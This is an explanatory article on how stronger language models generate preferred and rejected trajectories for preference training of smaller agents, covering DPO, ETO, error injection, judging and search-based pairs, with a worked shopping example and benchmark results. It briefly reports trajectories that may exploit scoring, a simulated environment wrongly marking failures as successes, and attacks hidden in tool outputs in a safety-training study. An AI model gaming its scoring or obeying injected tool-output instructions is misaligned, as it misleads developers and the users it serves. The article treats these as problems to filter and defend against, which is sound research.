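# Using stronger models to generate preference data for training language model agents

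## What is preference data for agents, and why have a stronger model make it?

Preference data is a set of training comparisons, each containing a task, two attempts at it, and a label showing which attempt is better. For a chatbot, the attempts are two replies to the same question. For a language model agent, which acts over many turns, each attempt is a whole sequence of actions and the responses the agent received. Small models seldom find a good sequence by themselves, and people are slow to write or grade one. Developers therefore often use a stronger model to produce the better attempt, and sometimes the worse attempt or the label as well.

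### Agents, steps and trajectories

A language model on its own only produces text. It becomes an agent when software carries out what it writes, such as a search or a click, and returns the result so that the model can choose its next action. *A Survey on the Optimization of Large Language Model-based Agents* (Du, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes an agent, which plans, selects tools and adjusts its behaviour on its own initiative, from a model that calls tools only when prompted. The survey adds that language models learn by predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word), which prepares them poorly for long tasks, so agents need their own training.

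A user asks a shopping agent to buy a red mug for under $15. A strong model does this in five steps: it searches for "red mug", opens a result, selects the colour, opens the details to check the price, and buys. A step is one action by the agent and the response it gets, such as a click and the page that loads. A weaker model given the same instruction loops between the results and the product pages and buys the wrong mug at step 15. The full record of either attempt (instruction, actions, responses) is a trajectory, and running a model in the environment to produce one is a rollout. The strong model is the teacher, and the weaker one, which the developer wants to improve, is the student. The two trajectories form a preference pair when the five-step one is marked as preferred and the fifteen-step one as rejected.

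Researchers use a benchmark much like this. In WebShop, a simulated shopping site, an agent follows a buying instruction and receives a score between 0 and 1 for how well its purchase matches. Song, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *Trial and Error*, trained agents there and in two text worlds, ScienceWorld (school science experiments) and ALFWorld (household chores). Their expert trajectories average 4.9 turns in WebShop, 14.4 in ScienceWorld and 10.1 in ALFWorld. In symbols, a trajectory is

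$$\tau = (u, a_1, o_1, \dots, o_{n-1}, a_n),$$

where $u$ is the instruction, $a_j$ the agent's $j$-th action (including any reasoning it writes first) and $o_j$ the environment's response. The probability that a model produces $\tau$ is the product of the probabilities of its actions, each one given everything that came before it.

### Supervised fine-tuning and what it leaves out

The simplest way to use a teacher needs no pairs. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the student to reproduce the teacher's trajectories. At each point where the teacher acted, training raises the probability that the student would write the same action after the same history, by minimising

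$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} = -\sum_{j=1}^{n} \log \pi_\theta(a_j \mid u, a_1, o_1, \dots, o_{j-1}),$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the student and $\theta$ stands for its adjustable weights.

SFT can improve an agent substantially. Song and colleagues started with Llama-2-7B-Chat, a small open model from 2023. SFT raised its completion rate from 7.5% to 33.0% on WebShop tasks and from 0% to 60.0% on familiar types of ALFWorld task. GPT-4, which generated some of the WebShop training trajectories, completed 34.0% of the WebShop tasks.

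But SFT never contrasts the right action with a likely wrong one. On the product page, it makes "select red" more probable, which slightly lowers the total probability of the alternatives because probabilities sum to one. Nothing in the data identifies "back to results" as the mistake this particular student is likely to make. Chen and Yuille (2026), in *Agentic-DPO*, call such a training signal positive-only, and their agent experiments suggest how much the missing contrast matters. On τ-bench retail, where an agent handles shop requests from a simulated customer, a 9-billion-parameter student succeeded on 21.7% of tasks after SFT and 41.4% after a method that paired each expert action with a wrong action sampled from the student. That method also rewrote the trajectories in several formats, but SFT with the same rewriting reached only 23.8%, so the contrast explains most of the gain. On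 StableToolBench, a tool-use benchmark where SFT with rewriting already scored 92.2%, the full method added about two points.

When a student is trained by imitation, its errors also build up over many steps once it departs from the teacher's trajectory, and preference pairs built on that trajectory do not fix this.

### From a pair to a loss

Training on pairs requires a rule that turns "this one is better" into a number. The usual choice is the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for paired comparisons of any kind. It gives each item a hidden score $r$ and lets the probability of a preference depend only on the difference between two scores:

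$$P(\tau_w \succ \tau_l \mid u) = \frac{e^{r(u,\tau_w)}}{e^{r(u,\tau_w)} + e^{r(u,\tau_l)}} = \sigma\big(r(u,\tau_w) - r(u,\tau_l)\big).$$

$\tau_w$ is the preferred trajectory (the winner), $\tau_l$ is the rejected one (the loser), and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5. The probability is 0.73 if the winner scores 1 point higher and 0.95 if it scores 3 points higher.

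The older way to use this model, reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a separate reward model to predict $r$ and then trains the language model to earn high rewards. According to Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*, the procedure keeps four models in memory at once. Direct preference optimization (DPO) needs two. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, derived it from the same goal: earn as much reward as possible, minus a penalty of weight $\beta$ for drifting away from a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, a frozen copy of the student from before preference training. The best possible model for that goal has a known form,

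$$\pi^*(\tau \mid u) = \frac{1}{Z(u)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(\tau \mid u)\, e^{r(u,\tau)/\beta},$$

in which $Z(u)$ makes the probabilities sum to one. Computing $Z(u)$ would mean summing over every possible trajectory, which is hopeless. Solving for the score, however, gives

$$r(u,\tau) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(\tau \mid u)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\tau \mid u)} + \beta \log Z(u),$$

and the last term depends on the task alone. Both trajectories in a pair share a task, so the term vanishes when Bradley–Terry subtracts one score from the other. Putting the student $\pi_\theta$ in the place of $\pi^*$ and taking the negative logarithm yields the DPO loss for one pair:

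$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log \frac{\pi_\theta(\tau_w \mid u)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\tau_w \mid u)} - \log \frac{\pi_\theta(\tau_l \mid u)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\tau_l \mid u)}\right]\right).$$

Each fraction is a trajectory's probability under the current student divided by its probability under the reference model. The expression inside $\sigma$ is the margin, and training adjusts $\theta$ to lower the average loss over all pairs. Rafailov and colleagues wrote the formula for single replies and tested it on those. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the version for agents, which differs only in using whole trajectories instead of replies.

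Only the tokens of the agent's own actions count towards these probabilities. The student reads the instruction and the shop's pages as context but doesn't generate them, so Song and colleagues mask out their tokens. This doesn't affect the comparison, because the chance that the shop returns a given page after a given click is the same whichever model clicked, and would cancel in each fraction.

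Suppose now that $\beta$ is 0.1, the value Song and colleagues used for WebShop, and that the pair is the two mug trajectories. Before preference training the student and the reference model are identical, so the margin is 0, the modelled preference 0.5 and the loss about 0.69. After some training, the five-step trajectory has gained 5 in log-probability against the reference, which makes it about 148 times as probable as before, and the fifteen-step one has lost 5. The margin is then

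$$0.1 \times \big(5 - (-5)\big) = 1,$$

the modelled preference is $\sigma(1) \approx 0.73$, and the loss is $-\log 0.73 \approx 0.31$. The pair also pulls less hard on the weights than it did. Rafailov and colleagues show that the gradient carries a factor of $\sigma(-\text{margin})$, which has dropped from 0.5 to 0.27, so training concentrates on pairs that the student still ranks wrongly.

The loss depends only on the difference between the two changes in log-probability. If the preferred trajectory had lost 5 and the rejected one 15, the margin would again be 1 and the loss 0.31, even though the student would have become less likely to buy the red mug in the teacher's way. Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer*, the manual for a widely used implementation, notes that DPO typically widens the margin by making the rejected item less likely rather than by making the preferred one more likely. To guard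 against this in agents, Chen and Yuille keep an SFT term in the loss. On StableToolBench, their 2-billion-parameter student scored 90.9% with the term and 72.5% without it. When they skipped the SFT stage before preference training, the score was zero because the student's output no longer parsed as valid actions. In practice, then, DPO follows SFT on the teacher's trajectories rather than replacing it.

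### From chat replies to agents

AI-generated preference data predates its use for training agents. In 2023, Rafailov and colleagues cited work in which a language model generated comparisons for traits such as harmlessness, with people contributing only a written rubric. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024), which studied general-purpose language models rather than agents, included synthetic preference data in its best overall recipe. That same year, Song and colleagues applied the DPO loss to whole agent trajectories in a method called exploration-based trajectory optimization (ETO). Most later methods also use DPO, which appears, alone or in combination, in nine of the eleven preference-based agent methods that Du and colleagues tabulate, mostly for student models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Newer work builds preference pairs within trajectories. *Verified Critical Step Optimization for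 LLM Agents* (2026), for example, builds them at the steps of failed runs where another action would have changed the outcome.

### Why the data comes from a stronger model

The DPO loss is the same whoever made the preference pair, so people could write and rank trajectories, or the student model could generate its own. Both options work less well as tasks get longer.

People take a long time to label agent failures. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025), three experts labelled 184 logs of failed runs by systems of several cooperating agents, naming the agent at fault, the decisive step and the reason. The work took 84 hours, or about 27 minutes a log, and the experts were unsure of 15% to 30% of their labels. Current trajectories can be very long. Failed ones in *SearchAuditor* (2026), a study of search agents, average 73.1 messages and 65,100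 tokens. *Failure as a Process* (2026), which covers 1,794 trajectories of coding agents with more than 63,000 steps in total, calls purely manual labelling "prohibitively expensive". Claude Opus 4.6 drafted the labels for that study and people checked them. Human annotators also often disagree. In *LongRCA Bench* (2026), 22 graduate students in computer science searched for the root cause of agent failures. Two annotators of the same trajectory chose the same step 40.3% of the time and were more than 20 steps apart 38.1% of the time.

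All of these studies measured the search for a faulty step, which is harder than choosing the better of two trajectories. Anyone can see that the wrong mug arrived, and WebShop checks this automatically. The cost of human labels therefore matters most when no automatic check exists or when training requires judging a particular step.

People can also supply the good trajectories, but these are not always the best training data. *MolmoWeb* (Gupta, Wolters and colleagues, 2026) collected 2,700 web-browsing trajectories from people and 2,700 from a model agent, using the same task instructions, and trained a student on each set. On WebVoyager, a benchmark of tasks on live websites, the student scored 53.0 with the model's trajectories and 35.4 with the human ones. The model's trajectories also led to higher scores on two other benchmarks. The training was SFT, without preference pairs. Gupta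 and colleagues suspect that people explore and take detours on unfamiliar sites, which makes their trajectories longer and noisier. The model agent also read a structured text description of each page, while people saw only the page, which may explain part of its advantage.

The student often struggles to produce good trajectories. Before training, Llama-2-7B-Chat completed no ScienceWorld or ALFWorld tasks, and the newer Qwen3.5 models of 2 to 9 billion parameters that Chen and Yuille tested succeeded on only 12.5% to 16.5% of τ-bench retail tasks. If every attempt at a task fails with the same score, the attempts can't be ranked. WebShop gives partial credit, so Song and colleagues could try DPO on only the untrained student's own trajectories, but its average reward fell from 17.9 to 12.5 out of 100. Fine-tuning the student on its own successful attempts reached 48.4, or 51.2 with DPO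 added afterwards. A student can therefore improve substantially without an expert when the environment grades its attempts, but SFT on expert trajectories reached 63.1 before any preference training.

### Four jobs for a teacher

A teacher can contribute to a pair by acting, spoiling, correcting or judging.

The simplest of these is acting, where the teacher does the task and its trajectory becomes the preferred item, like the five-step purchase of the mug. Song and colleagues had GPT-4 do this in WebShop and kept trajectories with a reward above 0.7. A perfect purchase earns 1, so some of their "expert" trajectories may have ended with a product that only partly matched the instruction.

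The teacher can spoil a good trajectory to produce a rejected one with a known fault. For example, it might remove only the colour selection from the mug purchase. For *SaFeR-ToolKit* (2026), Gemini 3.0 Pro introduced errors such as a missing tool call or invented tool content into 3,000 good examples, and a separate perturbation model then helped bring the total to 18,654 DPO pairs. The tools there are virtual and form part of a model's structured reasoning about the safety of image-and-text requests, so this evidence does not come from a full agent. *Aligning Agents via Planning* (2026) makes small edits to top-scoring agent trajectories to create near-misses that cannot be identified by length or formatting, but it uses them to test reward models, not to train agents.

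A teacher can correct the student's own attempt. For example, when the student leaves the right product page for the third time, the teacher writes the action it should have taken. In *Training LLM-Based Agents with Synthetic Self-Reflected Trajectories and Partial Masking* (2025), a teacher checks each of the student's steps and, after an error, explains the mistake and gives an action that would repair it. Trajectories that go on to succeed are used for SFT, but a wrong action and its replacement could also form a preference pair.

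Judging means reading finished trajectories and scoring or ranking them. Gupta and colleagues used a language model to discard failed web trajectories before training. Some environments, such as WebShop, report success themselves, so they don't need a judge for the outcome. Judgments of single steps are less reliable. The best automatic method that Zhang and colleagues tried in 2025 found the decisive step in 14.2% of failures. In the self-reflection method, the teacher both finds the error and writes the correction, so misreading a page can make both wrong.

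## How does a stronger model produce preferred and rejected trajectories?

A preference pair needs two trajectories for the same task and a reason to believe one is better. That reason may be a score from the environment, a judge's opinion, the way a developer constructed the pair, or only the reputation of the model that produced the preferred trajectory. The five recipes in use differ in which of these reasons they rely on, how many rollouts they need, and how they can fail.

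### The teacher succeeds and the student fails

The teacher buys the red mug in five steps, the student buys the wrong one at step 15, and WebShop scores both purchases. The trajectory with the higher reward becomes the preferred item. In March 2024, Song and colleagues turned this into a repeated procedure, ETO:

1. Train the student on the expert trajectories with SFT.
2. Have the student attempt every training task once, and record the environment's reward for each attempt.
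3. Compare each attempt with the expert trajectory for the same task. The one with the higher reward becomes the preferred item and the other the rejected one. If the rewards are equal, discard the pair.
4. Freeze a copy of the student as the reference model, and train the student on the pairs with DPO.
5. Return to step 2 with the new student.

The reward alone decides which trajectory is preferred. Because the 0.7 cut-off for GPT-4's WebShop trajectories allowed near matches, a student that buys exactly the right product can score higher than the "expert". Discarding ties removes pairs that the reward cannot rank, but it also shrinks the data. ALFWorld's reward is either 0 or 1, so if every expert trajectory succeeds, a student that completes 60% of the tasks yields pairs from only the other 40%. Trajectories with the same reward can also differ in efficiency. If the student had bought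 the right mug after 15 steps, ETO would have discarded the pair, even though the teacher needed only five.

In this work, "expert" refers to several sources, described in the appendix. The table lists these sources with the average rewards (out of 100) of GPT-4 and the student, Llama-2-7B-Chat.

| Test set | Source of the expert trajectories | GPT-4 | Student after SFT | Student after ETO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
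| WebShop | A few from people, others from GPT-4 | 63.2 | 63.1 | 67.4 |
| ScienceWorld, familiar tasks | Search algorithms supplied with the environment | 64.8 | 67.4 | 73.8 |
| ScienceWorld, unseen tasks | The same | 64.4 | 53.0 | 65.0 |
| ALFWorld, familiar tasks | People | 42.9 | 60.0 | 68.6 |
| ALFWorld, unseen tasks | People | 38.1 | 67.2 | 72.4 |

GPT-4 therefore acted as the teacher only in WebShop, though it also wrote the reasoning before each action where the original trajectories had none. All five rows show that success–failure pairs help a student after SFT, but only the first row uses a stronger model's own trajectories. In that row, the student outperformed GPT-4, probably in part because the reward filter had removed GPT-4's worse attempts from the training data. Two other open models, Llama-2-13B and Mistral-7B, gained 4.4 and 6.1 points from ETO on WebShop.

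One of the paper's examples closely resembles the mug task. The instruction was to buy a hair treatment in the "3pc" option. After SFT, the student found the product but bought it without choosing the option, and received a reward of 0.5. After ETO, it clicked the option before buying and received a reward of 1.

The failed attempts themselves seem to matter. When Song and colleagues instead added the student's successful attempts to the SFT data, WebShop reward rose only from 63.1 to 63.6. PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that trains directly on the reward, reached 64.2 in WebShop but dropped to 29.1 on ALFWorld's unseen tasks, far below SFT.

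Repeating the loop soon stopped helping. In WebShop and ScienceWorld, the student improved for two rounds and began to decline after the third. In ALFWorld, only the first round helped, and the second and third left the student worse than SFT alone. Song and colleagues attribute this to overfitting, because each round reuses the same tasks and fixed expert trajectories, which makes the pairs less and less varied. Collecting new failures each round is still worthwhile, because old ones go out of date. *No More Stale Feedback* (2026) compared a 4-billion-parameter agent's failures on the same held-out tasks early, midway and late in training. The typical failures changed substantially between phases in WebShop and changed less in ALFWorld.

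The loop also depends on the student it starts with. In the WebShop runs without expert data, training on pairs of the untrained student's own attempts lowered its reward, and ETO helped only after the student had been fine-tuned on its own successful attempts. Preference pairs are useful only when the preferred trajectories are good and the student can already produce similar ones.

#### Finding enough successes

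In this recipe, the result in the environment confirms which trajectory is better. Each task needs one teacher rollout, which every later round can reuse, and one new student rollout per round. This takes little compute as long as the teacher usually succeeds, which it may not on hard tasks. *TRIP-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of long interactive tasks, generated about 120,000 samples with DeepSeek-V3.2 and obtained only about 500 fully correct trajectories, or 0.4%. It then kept the tools and tool outputs fixed, gave error feedback, and allowed three rounds of repair, which raised the number of passing trajectories to about 9,000. Because some of these might have exploited the scoring, it kept only the roughly 3,000 with full marks for reasoning and planning.

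*EvoMCP* (2026) retries more selectively, repeating only runs that failed through the teacher's own errors rather than faults in the task, the checker or the software. It distils each of these failed runs into a short written procedure for recovering from that kind of error, which the teacher reads before starting again in a new session. It keeps only trajectories that pass the original check. If several pass, it prefers those with fewer tool errors, then those with less avoidable work, because a successful run can still contain poor steps. Both projects used the trajectories they kept for SFT, but the preferred trajectories in preference data need the same filtering.

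The environment's score can also be wrong. In *Training a Generally Curious Agent*, Tajwar, Jiang and colleagues (2025) trained agents on games such as twenty questions, often with another language model playing the environment. That model sometimes marked a failure as a success, so they added a second judge (a model or a program) to remove such cases.

#### When no automatic check exists

A financial analysis can't be verified as directly as a purchase in a shop, so in *FinTrace*, Cao, Li and colleagues (2026) followed ETO's pattern but replaced the reward with a judge. GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro supplied reference trajectories for questions that an agent answers with financial data tools. The researchers trained a student on some of these trajectories with SFT and had it attempt the remaining questions. They then compared each attempt with its reference, using a rubric-based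 evaluation that relies partly on a language model, and kept a pair only when the reference was judged better.

This shows that the reference is better than the student's attempt, but not that it is correct. A trajectory needed only one successful tool call to stay in the training pool, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 2.65 out of 5 for the factual correctness of its final answers on the project's own benchmark.

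The effect of DPO depended on the student. After SFT, the 32-billion-parameter student gave no final answer in 43.9% of trajectories. DPO cut this to 5.8% and raised answer quality from 1.93 to 2.71 out of 5. The 8-billion-parameter student became slightly worse after DPO. Its answer quality fell from 2.52 to 2.35, and its unfinished trajectories rose from 10.2% to 16.3%. It had begun to make more tool calls, often the wrong ones, and their output filled its context window before it could answer. Cao and colleagues used the same evaluation protocol to select the pairs and to grade the trained students, so part of the improvement at 32 billion parameters may reflect a better fit to that rubric.

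### The stronger model wins by assumption

A developer can skip checking the trajectories. The developer gives the mug instruction to a stronger and a weaker model, then labels the stronger model's trajectory as preferred and the weaker model's as rejected, regardless of what either model buys. This takes two rollouts and no grader, but the labels rely entirely on the assumption that the stronger model usually does better.

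How often that belief leads to a wrong label depends on both models' success rates on the task. In Song and colleagues' tests, GPT-4 completed 42.9% of the familiar ALFWorld tasks, and their 7-billion-parameter student completed 60.0% after SFT. Suppose a developer had treated GPT-4 as the stronger model and preferred its trajectory in every pair without checking the results. If the two models' successes were independent, GPT-4 alone would succeed in about 17% of pairs and the student alone in about 34%, so wrong labels would outnumber right ones by two to one. The remaining 49% would be ties, which this recipe keeps but ETO would have discarded.

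The untrained student completed no ALFWorld tasks, so pairing its trajectories with GPT-4's would never label a failed trajectory as preferred over a successful one. But both models would fail in 57% of pairs, and training on those pairs would make the student more likely to repeat GPT-4's failures. The assumption that the stronger model's trajectory is better is safest when the two models differ greatly in ability and the stronger one rarely fails. Size is a poor guide to ability. In Cao and colleagues' benchmark, a model with 120 billion parameters scored below one with 27 billion.

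A developer can make the assumption safer by giving the teacher the answer. *Magnet* (Yin, Wang et al., 2025) did this for agents that call functions over several turns of a conversation. It first generated the sequence of correct calls and the user requests that would lead to it, then gave the calls as hints to the teacher, Gemini 1.5 Pro, which produced the preferred trajectory. Without hints, the teacher succeeded on only 20.75% of the multi-turn tasks in BFCL-v3, a function-calling benchmark. A 14-billion-parameter student trained with SFT on the teacher's unhinted trajectories reached 18.88%, and one trained on the hinted trajectories reached 33.38%. When the untrained student replaced the teacher and received the hints, the result was still 27.12%. In this experiment, the hints mattered more than the strength of the model that wrote the trajectories.

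### The teacher spoils one good step

The teacher can also make a rejected trajectory from the five-step mug purchase by replacing "select red" with "select blue" and leaving the other steps unchanged. No one has to grade the two trajectories, because the developer knows that the edit made the second one worse.

This concentrates the DPO loss on the error. Write $\Delta(a_t)$ for the change in an action's log-probability relative to the reference model, given everything before it. If the two trajectories are identical up to step $j$, the changes before that step cancel, and the margin becomes

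$$\beta \sum_{t \ge j} \big[\Delta(a_t^w) - \Delta(a_t^l)\big],$$

where $w$ marks the preferred trajectory and $l$ the rejected one. (If one trajectory is shorter, its missing terms are zero.) The search for "red mug" drops out because both trajectories contain it. The final "buy" does not drop out, since it follows a different history in each. Training therefore also pushes somewhat against buying after the wrong colour, which is reasonable here but can penalise sound later steps in other tasks.

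Kim, In and colleagues (2026), in *PAIR*, describe the procedure in detail. They take a tool-use trajectory with at least three agent turns and pick one turn before the last at random. They then choose an error that fits it:

- a flawed inference
- a wrong tool or argument
- a misreading of the previous tool output
- reliance on information that later evidence has replaced

GPT-4o-mini rewrites the turn so that it looks plausible but is wrong. Every other turn stays the same, including the tool outputs that follow. This requires one call to a small model and no new rollout.

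Kim and colleagues use these trajectories to train a reward model that estimates from an agent's internal activations whether each step is correct. They keep the last turn identical in the clean and corrupted versions, so any difference in its score must come from the earlier error. Simpler reward models of this kind tended to reward steps that fitted the corrupted history, even when those steps continued the mistake. The new model, trained on both clean and corrupted trajectories, handled such steps better. A 7-billion-parameter agent trained by reinforcement learning with this model's scores succeeded on 24.9% of tasks in GTA, a tool-use benchmark, compared with 18.5% when it was rewarded only for the final answer.

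The unchanged tool outputs are a problem if the trajectory is used directly in DPO. After the click on "blue", the page would still show a red mug, so the student would learn from a sequence that the shop could never produce. *Failure Makes the Agent Stronger* (2025) breaks one tool call in a clean trajectory and has a language model write the error message that would follow. This makes the trajectory more coherent, though the message is still invented. Running the altered action in the real environment would give a real response, but it would require a new rollout from that point.

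An error the teacher introduces may also be harmless. Suppose the teacher deletes the price check and the mug happens to cost $12. The purchase is still correct, so the "rejected" trajectory succeeds in fewer steps. It is labeled rejected because the teacher was told to write an error, and only running it in the environment would show whether the error changed the outcome.

Then there is the question of whether the student makes such mistakes at all. Kim and colleagues trained their scorer with one of the four error types left out and found only a small loss of accuracy on that type, but GPT-4o-mini had written all four. Yin and colleagues took the errors from the student instead. They sampled ten trajectories per task from it after SFT, had a judge pick out the wrong function calls, and used those calls as misleading hints for generating the rejected trajectories. Multi-turn success rose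 to 37.88%, against 36.25% with rejected trajectories sampled from the student at random. That is a modest gain for the extra work. (Chen and Yuille likewise take wrong actions from the student, but compare single actions.)

For chat models, every turn of a conversation can be spoiled. *MUSIC* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used Gemini 1.5 Pro to simulate both the user and the assistant in two copies of a dialogue. In one copy, a hidden change to the user's message led the assistant to answer slightly worse at every turn. A reward model trained on an existing dataset plus about 31,000 of these pairs selected better multi-turn replies than one trained without them. Gemini 1.5 Pro also judged which replies were better, and the test involved no agents.

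The teacher can also repair a bad trajectory. Gong, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *Guided by Trajectories*, generated several tool-use trajectories for each of 10,000 questions with known answers and had a language model rewrite the weak ones. Each successful repair is paired with its original, and the pairs again train a reward model. The evidence for which trajectory is better is stronger here, because a trajectory with a wrong final answer automatically counts as low quality. But among trajectories with correct answers, the score also penalises repetition, extra length and words such as "maybe" or "recheck", so a trajectory can be rejected for double-checking its work.

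### The teacher ranks the student's attempts

Suppose the student attempts the mug task four times. It buys the right mug in 6 steps on the first attempt and in 15 on the second, buys a blue mug on the third, and buys nothing on the fourth. A teacher can read and rank all four attempts without doing the task itself, and the best and worst can then form a preference pair.

*Learning When to Act or Refuse* (Agarwal, Siyan and colleagues, 2026) applied this to the safety of tool-using agents, where there was no environment reward. GPT-4o compared every pair among four attempts, making six comparisons, and chose the safer and more appropriate attempt or declared a tie. An attempt got 1 point for each win and half a point for each tie, so scores ran from 0 to 3. If the judge always preferred the earlier-listed outcome, the four mug attempts would score 3, 2, 1 and 0. Comparing every pair of $n$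 attempts takes $n(n-1)/2$ comparisons, so ten attempts would need 45.

Agarwal and colleagues used these scores in GRPO rather than DPO. GRPO is a reinforcement learning method that reinforces attempts scoring above their group's average. For Qwen2.5-7B, training halved the measured harm on malicious tasks, from 0.18 to 0.09. The team also tried a judge that labelled each attempt separately as appropriate or inappropriate. If all four attempts receive the same label, the group provides no training signal, whereas comparing them may still produce different scores. Attacks hidden in tool outputs succeeded 44% of the time with separate labels and 33% with comparisons. Several other differences between the two judges were within the variation across repeated runs, so the evidence for comparisons is moderate.

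Since the student produces every attempt, the preferred trajectory is always one it can produce. But a ranking can pick a preferred trajectory even when every attempt fails. If all four attempts buy the wrong mug, the judge may still favour one, and DPO would make that purchase more likely. An environment that gave all four the same reward would produce no pair. Rankings also become less informative as the student's behaviour becomes more consistent. During Agarwal and colleagues' training, the share of comparisons that ended in a tie rose from about half to three quarters. The judge's biases also enter the data, including a preference for attempts in one position in the prompt.

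Giving the judge the correct answer makes its task easier. *DPO Learning with LLMs-Judge Signal for Computer Use Agents* (2025) describes a pipeline in which GPT-4o receives the correct answer and ten responses from a 2-billion-parameter computer-use model, and scores all ten in one prompt. These appear to be single responses, not whole trajectories. One way of forming pairs is to match each response that scores below 80 with the correct answer, which guarantees a good preferred item. Another is to pair the model's responses with each other, so that both items stay close to what the model would write.

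The teacher doesn't need to rank the attempts when the environment can score them. Tajwar and colleagues sampled many varied attempts at each game and preferred the one that succeeded in the fewest turns. They drew the rejected attempt at random from those that failed or took substantially longer, because always choosing the worst would have made the data less diverse. In the mug example, this rule could pair the six-step purchase with either the 15-step one or a failure.

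### Failed branches of a search

The recipes so far run each attempt once from start to finish, whereas a search tries several actions from the same point and follows each one further. From the results page for "red mug", the teacher might open one product, find that it comes only in blue, go back, and open another that comes in red. The path that ends in the right purchase becomes the preferred trajectory, and the abandoned path becomes the rejected one. Both share every step up to the results page, so those steps cancel in the DPO margin as they do for a spoiled trajectory, but here the environment produced every response.

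TP-LLaMA, a 2024 method by Sijia Chen and colleagues, is an early example for tool use. It takes preference pairs from the errors in "inference trees", the branching records of such searches. Cao and colleagues cite it as a precedent for their own use of SFT followed by DPO. Later methods choose among the branches more deliberately. For example, Du and colleagues describe OPTIMA, which ranks pairs of points in a search tree by how much ancestry they share and how far their rewards differ, and uses the top-ranked pairs for DPO.

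The final outcomes show which of two branches did better, but they are weaker evidence about which choice was better at the step where the branches split. A good product choice can still lead to failure if the agent later forgets to select the colour. Trying several continuations from each point reduces the risk of misjudging a step, but the number of paths grows quickly. Three options at each of five steps give $3^5 = 243$ complete paths, although practical searches explore only some of them. The environment must also allow a return to an earlier state, which is possible with a shop's results page but not after an email has been sent.

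It is uncertain whether the extra rollouts are worth the compute. Kim and colleagues tested Tree-GRPO and AT²PO, two reinforcement learning methods that compare branches of a search, on a 7-billion-parameter student. The student succeeded on 19.3% of GTA tasks with Tree-GRPO and 18.7% with AT²PO, compared with 18.5% with ordinary GRPO with a reward only at the end. On ToolBench, a larger collection of tool-use tasks, it scored 39.4% and 38.1%, compared with 38.8% with GRPO. These differences are smaller than the variation between runs. Kim and colleagues were proposing a rival method, and their test did not involve DPO or a stronger teacher, so it is only indirect evidence about search-based preference pairs.

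A cheaper approach compares existing trajectories at the point where they diverge. *Self-Evolution for Multi-Turn Tool-Calling Agents via Divergence-Point Preference Learning* (2026) takes a failed run and searches the agent's successful runs of the same task for a matching situation. The two situations must concern the same item, have the same kind of unfinished goal, and agree on at least 40% of the known details. What the agent did next in the successful run is then preferred over what it did next in the failed run. All the preferred examples come from the agent's own successes, so no stronger model is involved. However, when two situations agree on only 40% of the known details, the action that worked in one may be wrong in the other.

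For long tasks, some researchers train only on the step where the two trajectories diverge. *EvoCUA* (2026), which trains computer-use agents, calls whole-trajectory preference training "ill-suited for long-horizon tasks" because the two trajectories soon reach different states, and it applies DPO to single steps at critical forks. Song and colleagues had earlier found that whole trajectories worked better than their step-level variant on WebShop's short tasks.

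## Should whole trajectories be compared, or single steps?

In most recent experiments, comparing single steps has produced better agents than comparing whole trajectories, though an early test found the opposite. The outcome depends heavily on how researchers decide which step was better. The difficulty is credit assignment, which means working out how much each action in a long attempt contributed to the result.

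### Why a failed trajectory misleads

The student's failed mug purchase took 15 steps, and many of them were reasonable. It searched for "red mug", opened plausible results and read the details. Whole-trajectory DPO does not separate these steps from the mistakes. Write $m$ for the margin and $h_t$ for everything that precedes action $a_t$. For one pair, training moves the weights in the direction

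$$\beta\,\sigma(-m)\left[\sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t^w \mid h_t^w) - \sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t^l \mid h_t^l)\right].$$

All fifteen rejected actions carry the same factor, $\beta\,\sigma(-m)$, which is 0.05 at the start of training if $\beta$ is 0.1. Training therefore penalizes the sensible search with the same weight as the wrong purchase. If both trajectories open with identical steps, the terms for those steps cancel. But agents often write reasoning before each action, and two models rarely word it identically, so even two identical searches may cancel only in part. Training also reinforces any unnecessary steps the teacher took in the preferred trajectory.

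Over many pairs, some of this evens out. Sensible searches also occur in preferred trajectories, so the upward and downward pushes on them roughly cancel, while buying without choosing a colour occurs mainly in rejected ones. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey of credit assignment, describes DPO as implicitly learning a value for each token, though the value is hard to extract. This balancing needs many varied pairs, but Song and colleagues had only 1,483 to 3,321 training tasks per environment.

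Estimates of the damage are rough. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to post-training, says that pairing whole trajectories lowers the success rate by about 6.5%, a figure from work on another method, TGPO. *Verified Critical Step Optimization for LLM Agents* trained an 8-billion-parameter agent with ETO over several rounds and tested it on the easiest questions in GAIA, a benchmark that requires searching and using tools. The agent improved at first but had fallen below its SFT score by the third round. The paper attributes the decline to penalizing every step of a failed trajectory. Song and colleagues attributed a similar decline to overfitting, so the decline alone doesn't establish the cause.

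### An early test that favoured whole trajectories

Song and colleagues tried step pairs in 2024. They replayed the expert trajectory up to a chosen step, then let the student pick the next action and finish the task. The preferred action was the one, student's or expert's, that led to the higher final reward. The table gives the average WebShop reward for each kind of pair.

| Preference pairs | Learning rate | $\beta$ | Reward |
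|---|---|---|---|
| None (SFT only) | – | – | 63.1 |
| Whole trajectories | $10^{-6}$ | 0.1 | 67.4 |
| Single steps | $10^{-6}$ | 0.1 | 8.3 |
| Single steps | $10^{-7}$ | 0.5 | 62.8 |
| Both kinds | $10^{-6}$ | 0.1 | 64.3 |

Training on step pairs with the settings that worked for whole trajectories dropped the student's score below the 17.9 it had before any training. A learning rate ten times lower and a stronger constraint to stay close to the reference model prevented the collapse, but the student then scored about the same as it had after SFT.

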